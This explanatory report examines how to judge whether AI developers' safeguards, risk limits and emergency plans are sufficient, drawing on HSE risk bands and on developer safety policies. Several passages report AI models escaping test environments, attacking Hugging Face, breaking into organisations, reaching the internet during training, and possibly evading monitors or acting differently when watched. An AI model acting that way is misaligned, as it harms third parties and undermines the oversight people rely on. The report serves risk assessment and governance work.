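# How to judge whether AI developers' safeguards and emergency preparedness are sufficient

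## What it means to call safeguards sufficient

Leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test their new models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. When a company finds such an ability, it adds safeguards, which are measures meant to stop the model from causing serious harm or to limit the harm. The company then has to say whether the safeguards are sufficient, and regulators, customers and the public have to decide whether to believe it.

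Many of these companies follow a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangers the company tests for and which safeguards it then requires. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include safeguards for models in use, but only eight include conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

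The question became pressing in 2026, when models began to reach abilities that the frameworks had treated as future dangers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two developments that summer that made the work urgent. OpenAI's own models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and a coming model named Astra showed signs of reaching the highest level of danger OpenAI had defined for cybersecurity.

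### From test to decision

A safety framework is built around capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model reaches "High" if it would significantly increase an existing danger, and "Critical" if it would introduce an unprecedented kind of danger. The harm OpenAI has in mind is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

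Testers try to measure everything a model can do. They run it at its strongest settings, in a version that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker would try to get the same setup. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since people often find ways to get more out of a model after its release.

If the model reaches a threshold, staff list the ways it could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards for each and decide how to measure whether they work. They also estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. An internal advisory group reads all this and can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. The company's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees them.

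Astra went through the whole sequence in about four weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It delayed parts of the model's development, strengthened its protections and ran more tests. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, with the most advanced cybersecurity functions open only to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, among those the company has held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

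Residual risk is easy to confuse with the success rate of a safeguard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unprotected model would lead to one severe attack in a thousand years, and that the safeguards would stop nine such attacks in ten. The residual risk is then one attack in ten thousand years. OpenAI published one part of such a calculation for Astra. In tests where people or programs tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the residual risk also depends on how many people try, how much damage they could do with an answer, and how often other safeguards catch what the model lets through.

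### Three kinds of danger

Safeguards have to match the way harm could happen. People may misuse a model, the model may take harmful action that nobody asked for, or someone may steal it by copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Safeguards that are sufficient against one threat may not be sufficient against another. A company whose model refuses nearly every dangerous request and which checks each customer's identity may have strong protection against misuse by customers. But a thief who has the weights can run the model on his own machines, without identity checks, and retrain it until it stops refusing. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* likewise notes that users can alter models whose weights are public to get past the safeguards, and that the developer has very little control over what happens next. Even perfect security for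 the weights would not stop a customer from misusing the model through an ordinary account.

Neither protection does much against a model that causes harm by itself. The attack on Hugging Face involved no malicious user and happened during internal testing, so safeguards that start at release would have come too late. OpenAI therefore requires protection against Astra's own unauthorised actions during development as well as after release. One danger can also make others worse. OpenAI warns that a model that is good at breaking into computer systems might get around the company's own monitoring, which is needed to track every other risk.

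A claim that a model's "safeguards are sufficient" is therefore incomplete until the developer adds which danger it has in mind.

### Three questions in one word

Even for a single danger, the word "sufficient" contains three questions:

1. Is the residual risk low enough?
2. Is the evidence for that estimate good enough?
3. What happens if the safeguards fail anyway?

Judging whether safeguards reduce risk enough requires an acceptance criterion, a rule set in advance for how much risk may remain. The AI industry has no common criterion. In early December 2026, Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had set out a clear, universally accepted point at which a model becomes too capable to deploy.

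Similar risk estimates can rest on evidence of different strength. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed how much Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 adds to the risk of a chemical or biological catastrophe. According to the Center for AI Safety, SecureBio called the risk "very low but not negligible" for known types of weapon and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new ones. The two assessments differ mainly in how sure the reviewers were.

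Risk can fall while the evidence about it gets weaker. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra stays within its authorised limits better than its predecessor but is harder to monitor. If both findings are right, the model is less likely to misbehave, but the company is less able to notice if it does. A single overall mark for safety would average the two findings and hide the decline in monitoring.

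The last question concerns emergency preparedness, meaning the plans, powers, staff and practice that a developer has ready for when its safeguards fail. Two failures at OpenAI in 2026 show how much this preparedness can vary. In July, its models were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised. In September, another model in training got past a barrier and reached the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and it now has a central control that can stop research models within 35 seconds of a command. Containment failed both times, but if OpenAI's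 own figures are accurate, the second failure had far less time to grow.

Fast response helps a great deal while an AI system spends hours probing a network, but very little once a pathogen is spreading. OpenAI tracks only dangers whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and a good emergency plan cannot make up for a high residual risk of such harm.

### Four claims that are easy to mistake for sufficiency

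Developers and their critics often argue about questions related to sufficiency rather than sufficiency itself. A company may show that it followed its own policy, does as well as its competitors, used the best methods available, or has had nothing terrible happen. All of these can be true even if a model's safeguards are too weak.

The claim outsiders meet most often is that a company complies with its own policy, and its weakness is that the company wrote the policy. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI publicly admits the change, and that it stays more protective than the other developer. If OpenAI did this, it would still comply with its policy, even though its safeguards would be weaker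 and the world more dangerous than before the competitor's release. The framework's central standard, that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, is also vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. Under such a standard, a company complies if it is satisfied with its own work. The company can also change the policy. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework while its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The new version may well be stricter, but outsiders would still have to judge whether it is strict enough.

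A developer's safeguards can be the best in the industry and still be insufficient if the whole industry falls short. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, graded eight AI companies in December 2025 and gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the best marks. Flash's *«Το AI ρυθμίζεται λιγότερο από ένα σάντουιτς»* reports that the institute's reviewers still found that no company had a workable plan for keeping highly capable systems under human control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said he was looking for proof that the yearly risk of losing control was below one in a hundred million, the level he says nuclear reactors must meet. He says the companies concede that the risk might be one in ten or even one in three. His figures for the companies are open to dispute, but if they are even roughly right, the best-graded developer is still very far from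 meeting the nuclear standard.

Even the best safeguards available today may not be sufficient, because how much protection a model needs depends on how dangerous it is. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends the companies' early commitments as first versions to try out and improve, and warns against confusing them with risk management in mature industries. In September 2026, OpenAI described safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, as an aspiration, and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power (quoted in The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). Two months later, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly asking whether some unreleased models could be released safely at all (Business Standard, *AI safety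 debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*). If their doubts are justified, a company could install every safeguard known today and still have a model it should not release.

The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that safeguards are sufficient, for two reasons. First, people may not know what has already gone wrong. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments, as early as April. Its record had looked clean until then. Second, several years without a disaster can be the most likely outcome even with bad safeguards. If safeguards left a 5% chance of catastrophe each year, which hardly anyone would accept, the chance of five years without one would still be 0.95^5, or about 77%. OpenAI accepts this point, writing that some risks may need significant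 safeguards even though the harm has never occurred.

### Who judges, and what each judge can see

The developer has the most evidence, including unreleased models, full test results and incident logs, but it also earns money from a favourable verdict. Much of the testing stays inside the companies, as Kumari writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object that Google alone decided how to set its threshold, whether a model had crossed it and what to do about it. They point out that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products. People inside a company may also disagree with its judgement. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026, complaining that AI companies "aren't being nearly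 careful enough" (quoted in thezvi, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*).

Outside evaluators bring independence and expertise, but they usually see what the developer decides to show them. Under OpenAI's framework, they test a model's safeguards if the company thinks the release warrants it and good testers are available. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that Google DeepMind pays its own external evaluators, which raises doubts about how freely they can report bad news. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for independent testing, but the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) cites experts who suspect that the companies also want to set the terms of their own oversight.

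Regulators see what the law requires a company to hand over. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risks must also assess and reduce those risks and test the models against deliberate attack. Courts can often order a company to produce internal records that no regulator has asked for, but they generally do so after someone has been harmed, when everyone involved already knows the outcome.

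Public graders have the least access to the companies they assess. For the Future of Life Institute's index, eight experts scored the companies on 35 indicators, using public material and the companies' survey answers, according to InfoCom's *Ανεπαρκή τα μέτρα ασφαλείας των κολοσσών της ΤΝ έναντι των παγκόσμιων προτύπων* (2025). The largest gaps they found came partly from limited transparency, so a low grade can mean that a company's safeguards are weak or that it has published too little for outsiders to tell.

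## Setting the limit: how much risk may remain

A company has to set its limit, or acceptance criterion, before it sees its risk estimate, because otherwise it can always pick a limit that the estimate meets. For AI, the criterion can take three forms: a number, such as the highest yearly probability of a disaster that society will accept; a capability threshold, which replaces the number with a test of what the model can do; or a limit on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, such as the models already on the market.

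Older industries with dangerous technology often set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing may happen at most once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The regulator sets the aviation limit, so an aircraft maker cannot relax it when a new design falls short.

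### The British bands

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, has worked with limits of this kind for decades. HSE published its first comparison of nuclear and other risks in 1988, when public worry about nuclear power was growing. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* set out a general scheme with three bands:

- **Unacceptable.** The operator must reduce the risk or give up the activity, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it.
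- **Tolerable.** People put up with the risk for the sake of the benefits, on condition that the operator assesses it properly, keeps it as low as is reasonably practicable and reviews it from time to time.
- **Broadly acceptable.** The risk is about as small as those that people treat as trivial in daily life. HSE does not usually ask for more, though the operator must still take any reasonable precaution.

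An operator whose risk falls in the middle band, below the upper limit, must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost too much for the risk it removes. Under the same scheme, an AI developer could meet its numerical limit and still be at fault for leaving out a cheap and effective safeguard.

HSE gives these figures for the boundaries:

| Risk | Yearly limit | What the limit separates |
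|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 | Tolerable from unacceptable |
| Death of a member of the public who bears the risk for society's benefit | 1 in 10,000 | Tolerable from unacceptable |
| Death of any individual | 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable from tolerable |
| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 people or more | 1 in 5,000 | Tolerable from unacceptable |

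Limits on individual risk are a poor guide to catastrophes. If an AI-assisted attack killed 1,000 people every ten years in a country of 70 million, each inhabitant's yearly risk of dying in one would be one in 700,000. That is close to the broadly acceptable band, but hardly anyone would accept such attacks. HSE recognises this problem and sets a separate limit for accidents that kill many people.

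HSE based that limit, one in 5,000, on a political judgement about one place. Ministers had decided that the risk to people living near Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames, was just tolerable after improvements. HSE calls all its limits guidelines for use with common sense, and adds that they rarely decide a case because most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, for example, the yearly death rate in construction was one in 21,438, far below the limit for workers.

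Whether the operator follows established good practice usually decides a case, and HSE expects operators to follow it whatever the risk estimate. AI developers cannot rely on good practice as much, because HSE notes that it may not exist for hazards that are new or little studied. Decisions about AI would therefore have to depend more on a numerical limit than decisions about chemical plants do.

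### A worked limit for AI

A regulator setting a limit for AI disasters that kill 1,000 people or more could start from HSE's rule that an accident killing 50 or more may happen at most once in 5,000 years. A thousand deaths is 20 times as many, so if the permitted frequency falls in proportion to deaths, a disaster of that size may happen at most once in 100,000 years. If five developers share this limit equally, each may cause one at most once in 500,000 years. A developer whose safeguards left a chance of one such disaster in 10,000 years would have 50 times its share of the risk.

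The multiplication is easy, but every step rests on an assumption that a critic could reject:

1. *The Canvey Island judgement applies to AI.* HSE says that its criterion is directly applicable only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam. AI is further away still, since the disaster might be a deliberate attack and the victims could live anywhere.
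2. *The limit falls in proportion to deaths.* A regulator might think one disaster with 1,000 deaths worse than twenty with 50 each. If the limit fell with the square of the deaths, the whole industry would get one disaster in two million years.
3. *The industry shares one limit.* HSE's figure covers a single site, and the chemical industry has many. If each of the five AI developers could use the full limit of one in 100,000, their combined risk would be about one in 20,000. A shared limit makes sense if the aim is to protect the public, who face all five developers at once, but it is a stricter rule than HSE's.
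4. *There are five developers, and they get equal shares.* Someone would have to decide whether a sixth company gets a share, and whether a company with ten models gets more than a company with one.

Each developer would then have to divide its share among its models, and among misuse, theft and harmful action by the model itself. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" of this kind, with a limit on the risk from each component of an AI system. But Ziosi and colleagues find that current safety frameworks mostly judge each danger separately and often don't explain how to add the dangers up. It is also unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Under a risk budget it would, because one danger could use up the developer's entire share.

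For the largest harms, the proportional rule sets limits that nobody could check. It would allow an event that kills all eight billion people once every 800 billion years, which is many times the age of the universe.

Even so, a numerical limit has the strong advantage of applying to the harm itself. Outsiders can compare one developer with another, or AI with aviation, and they can see when a company has relaxed its standard. But showing that a developer meets the limit requires a lot of evidence. HSE also warns that strict upper limits can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases and so impose disproportionately costly precautions.

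### Capability thresholds as stand-ins

AI developers mostly avoid stating a probability. According to Ziosi and colleagues, they usually turn their acceptance criteria into capability thresholds. These are more practical because a tester can find out within a week whether a model completes a difficult hacking exercise, whereas nobody can observe the yearly probability that a criminal group will use the model to shut down a power grid.

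Two models with the same test score can carry very different risks, because risk depends on more than ability. A model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen is more dangerous if millions of people can use it than if only fifty vetted scientists can, and more dangerous still if the materials are easy to buy. According to *CENTRY*, a model's risk can also change with the data, the computing power and the conditions of use.

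A company can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but the threshold also cannot show when they are enough, because safeguards do not change the model's underlying ability. The main criticism of current practice in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is that a company that does not measure risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it, and cannot justify a claim that they suffice.

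A threshold would be a better stand-in for a limit on risk if the company derived it from a stated amount of harm and left a margin for error. Neither practice is common. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) criticises developers' policies for lacking a well-defined risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance in numbers, because the framework referred only to "severe harm" without defining the term.

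The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to include a safety margin to cover improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and users who get around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave this margin out. They also find that some companies treat a threshold as a signal to stop, while others treat it as a signal to move to the next level of protection, so "our model has not crossed the threshold" means different things at different companies.

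### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model would add. Judging a model this way is sensible because withholding one that only repeats what anyone can find in a library protects nobody. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider the approach reasonable in general, and easier than measuring total risk. Testers can give one group of people the model and another only the internet, and compare how far each gets with a dangerous task, without needing to know how often such attacks happen in the world.

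*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends this approach where AI makes an existing danger worse, as with cyberattacks, but not for new dangers, such as AI systems that escape human control. It also recommends stating the increase as an absolute amount rather than only as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

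The result depends heavily on the baseline. Developers compare their models with human performance, the world at an earlier date, their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use no common baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* draws the most important distinction, which is whether the baseline includes modern AI. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without it, such as the technology of 2023, and stays fixed. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises whenever a more dangerous model is released.

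This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what a rising baseline can do. Suppose the models on the market create a yearly chance of 5 in a million of a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people, and the limit for the whole industry is 10 in a million. Each company's rule allows it to release a model that raises the current risk by no more than 25%.

| Release | Risk before (per million per year) | Risk after (per million per year) | Passes the 25% rule? | Total within the limit of 10? |
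|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 6.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 6.3 | 7.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 7.8 | 9.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth | 9.8 | 12.2 | Yes | No |

The industry has broken the limit even though every company has followed the rule. After eight releases, the risk would be nearly 30 in a million, about six times its starting level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth when developers use existing models as the baseline. An absolute allowance would slow the growth but not end it. If each release could add 1.25 in a million, the fifth release would break the limit instead of the fourth.

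The problem gets worse when a company uses a competitor's weak safeguards as a reason to weaken its own. Defenders of this practice make a serious argument that if an equally capable model with poor safeguards is already available, criminals will use that one, and a careful company that keeps its protections will lose time and customers without making anyone safer. They add that if careful companies fall behind, careless ones will lead the industry. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes a related argument that releasing a model's weights publicly adds very little risk if its abilities are already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

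For misuse, the reply holds only if criminals know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues, who set out these conditions, consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely, since models can have complementary strengths. The company would also need to know how capable the other model is and how well its developer protects it, which is hard to find out from outside. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* supports the use of marginal risk but acknowledges that most current evaluations do not systematically measure models against such baselines.

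The reply is even weaker for AI systems that cause harm by themselves. A criminal might use one dangerous model instead of another, but a second model that can cause harm by itself adds to the risk from the first. Williams and colleagues point out that two models, each with a 1% chance of escaping control, pose roughly twice the danger of one.

Judging developers by marginal risk, the risk each adds to what the others already pose, can make an extreme danger look small. A reply to the LessWrong essay *marginal risk is bs* suggests imagining three developers, each with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe is 99.2%, compared with 96% without the third developer. Each can truthfully claim to add only about three percentage points, although all three are running a risk that no regulator would allow.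 Another defence of working at such a company, also raised in the discussion, is that a responsible developer improves the odds of a good outcome. That may be true, but a developer who claims this benefit still has to show that the total risk is tolerable.

A fixed baseline would stop the drift, and a limit on total risk would show when the industry has to reduce it. Marginal risk could then be used where it works well, in helping to decide whether a particular safeguard on a particular model would make any difference.

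### Whether anyone can estimate the probabilities

A limit on total risk is useful only if someone can estimate the total, and many people doubt that anyone can. No AI system has caused a catastrophe of the size at issue, so the risk can't be estimated from how often such catastrophes have happened. A clean record is also weaker evidence that a developer meets the limit when the limit is very low. A developer relying only on its record would need about 300,000 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below one in 100,000.

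Ziosi and colleagues add that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and give a false impression of precision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, points to a further difference from older industries. Its paper *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* notes that the systems those industries assess, such as reactors, cannot actively subvert the assessment, whereas an AI system might behave better because an inspector is watching.

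Engineers in other fields have partly solved the problem of missing disasters by estimating the parts of an accident instead of the whole. Nuclear analysts work backwards from an accident to the faults that could cause it, and forwards from each fault to its possible results. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt this approach to AI. They choose a scenario, estimate the harm without AI, and then estimate how a model with a given test score would change each part of the following product:

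*expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $8 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 50%, the damage grows about fivefold, to roughly $40 million a year.

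An attack succeeds only if every step works, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance, succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises every step to 80%, the attack succeeds about 33% of the time. A moderate improvement across many steps can thus make an attack ten times as likely to succeed. A company can easily miss this effect if it tests each ability separately.

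Experts can estimate numbers that are missing from records. In the cybersecurity study, Murray and colleagues invited 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine estimated how AI would change a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized businesses, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Each gave a best guess and a range. A computer drew many values from those ranges and combined them to produce a range of possible damage. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate the experts.

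The best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, but the size of the increase was much less certain. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more about quantities as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert, apparently overlooking the level without AI, gave a figure only a third as high. In the ransomware scenario, the experts' estimates of the total increase were sometimes more than ten times the language model's. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. That caution matters more now that a model such as Astra has reached OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity, because the experts disagreed most about quantities for the most capable systems.

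These results support the critics' doubts about exact figures, but a wide range can still settle a decision. The developer should not go ahead if even the lowest credible estimate is above the limit, while the risk is within the limit if even the highest is below it. When the limit falls inside the range, the developer has not shown that its safeguards are sufficient, and needs better evidence, stronger protection or a narrower release. A coarse scale may be enough for this. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and others that sorts probabilities into bands that each span orders of magnitude.

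Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cybercrime by ten, and the recorded damage hardly changes, reviewers know the model needs correcting. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. Checking predictions against records works best for harms that happen often. It can improve estimates of ransomware losses within a few years, but it can do very little for estimates of an event expected once in 100,000 years.

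Risk models could also help justify capability thresholds. Murray and colleagues imagine a finding such as "above this test score, we are 90% confident that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion". A regulator that considered $1 billion too much could then set the limit at that score. Developers could measure the score before release, and outsiders could challenge the reasoning that connects it to the harm. The regulator would have to repeat the calculation as attackers, defences and ways of using AI models change.

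Even this may not work for some dangers, such as loss of control, for which Ziosi and colleagues say no relevant historical data exist. HSE has a rule for such cases that doesn't require a probability. If a hazard is so severe and so hard to control that nobody can find a reasonable measure they would trust to work, HSE places it in the unacceptable band and considers a ban. Britain banned the chemical 2-naphthylamine on these grounds in 1967, because it is a potent cause of cancer and exposure to it is very difficult to prevent. Applied to AI, the rule would put the burden on the developer. A catastrophic risk would be unacceptable if the developer could neither estimate it nor name a safeguard it had good reason to trust.

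## What developers' policies and the law accept as enough

HSE, as an outside regulator, sets limits that apply to every operator in an industry. AI developers write their own standards, mostly in terms that leave much to judgement, and the laws passed so far largely require them to follow those standards. The three leading developers define "enough" as follows.

| Company | What counts as enough | Who decides | What lets the company go ahead anyway |
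|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A "strong argument" that the catastrophic risk is contained | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic treats the standard as a recommendation to the whole industry, and may proceed if it thinks the benefits justify the risk |
| OpenAI | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The company's leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Leaders can overrule the group, and can lower safeguards after a competitor's less protected release |
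| Google DeepMind | A review showing that the risk is down to a manageable level | A governance body inside the company | Outsiders cannot tell which body, if any, could stop a release against the wishes of the executives |

### Anthropic's "strong argument"

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It covers four dangers: models that help people make known chemical or biological weapons, models that help expert teams invent new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research. For each danger, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and, separately, what every developer should do. The "strong argument" is in the second list.

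The more dangerous a model is, the more the developer's argument has to cover. If a model could help someone with a basic science degree make a known weapon, the developer should show that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the model normally or steal its weights. If a model can replace the rare experts needed to design a new weapon, the argument has to cover well-funded teams too. Once AI automates AI research, the argument has to cover the company's own insiders, including the chief executive, and attackers backed by leading states.

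Anthropic expects to meet the standard for known weapons and for sabotage but does not guarantee it, and it declines to commit to the whole list unilaterally. It also does not specify what counts as a strong argument. The company acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Earlier versions of the policy listed the controls a model needed at each level of danger, but Anthropic gave up such lists for future models because it found them too rigid. Although a list goes out of date, an outsider can check whether a company has followed it. An argument is harder to check, because two competent reviewers can disagree about its strength.

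Anthropic has also become vaguer about what counts as a catastrophe. Its first policy (Anthropic, 2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. The current policy gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples, and otherwise relies on the plain meaning of the word. An attack that killed 3,000 people would clearly have counted in 2023, but it is unclear whether it would count now.

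Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that assesses the residual risk from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company does next. The policy has no equivalent of HSE's upper limit, above which an operator must give up an activity whatever its benefits. Anthropic could therefore find that a model's risk was high but its benefits were greater, and release it without violating the policy.

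The policy makes one form of that decision harder. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own impose a high risk on the world, and wants to proceed partly because its own share of the risk is small, it needs the approval of its board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors. It must also publish what it knows about its competitors, what benefits it expects from proceeding, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make it hard to take the decision in secret, but they don't limit the level of risk at which the company can take it.

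At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full risk report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out information that readers would need to judge it. These reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release. A separate outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

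### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework may change the company's standard. OpenAI began the rewrite because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). However, it still used the existing version to classify Astra as Critical.

The company had meanwhile adopted a much more specific rule. OpenAI now requires continuous monitoring during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to the computing cost. An auditor could check each part of that rule, which would be hard to do with a standard like "sufficiently minimize". A safeguard that depends on a company's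 estimate of the danger is missing when the estimate is too low. OpenAI had left the model that attacked Hugging Face unmonitored because it underestimated what the model could do, but the new rule covers every model at or above a fixed level of capability.

Outsiders also find it hard to tell who at OpenAI does the assessing. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends removing the leaders' power to overrule the internal safety group.

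When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's capability thresholds, the company reviews the model's safety case before releasing it. Its Frontier Safety Framework now also covers manipulation, misaligned AI and the use of models inside the company. The Future of Life Institute gives the company credit for these additions but asks for measurable thresholds, an executive in charge of risk and an independent audit.

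Meta's framework now explains in more detail how the company identifies risks, and the institute mainly asks Meta for measurable thresholds and a way to audit compliance. The reviewers' criticism of xAI is more basic. They found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so the framework would not require any particular response if a test showed that a model was dangerous.

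### A threshold that was hard to recognise

Anthropic found that even a carefully defined threshold can be difficult to apply. It regards its threshold for automated research as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has at least doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one year. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, models gain by a factor of nine. A year at double speed would bring a gain by a factor of 81 (9 × 9), because the second year's growth multiplies the first.

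Anthropic revised this definition on 8 July 2026. It decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to leave the overall pace unchanged, because the trend might simply continue. This is defensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but it also means that AI could do a very large share of the research without crossing the threshold.

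Anthropic's August risk report described its models as of 15 July, a week after the revision. Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not. After reading her colleagues' investigation, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that the threshold seemed to have been crossed (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

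The measurement is too imprecise to settle a disagreement this small. METR's broader estimate of the acceleration was also about two, with a range from 1.3 to 3. Companies with best estimates of 1.97 and 2.03 are in practically the same position, but if the threshold is a strict cutoff, only one has to act.

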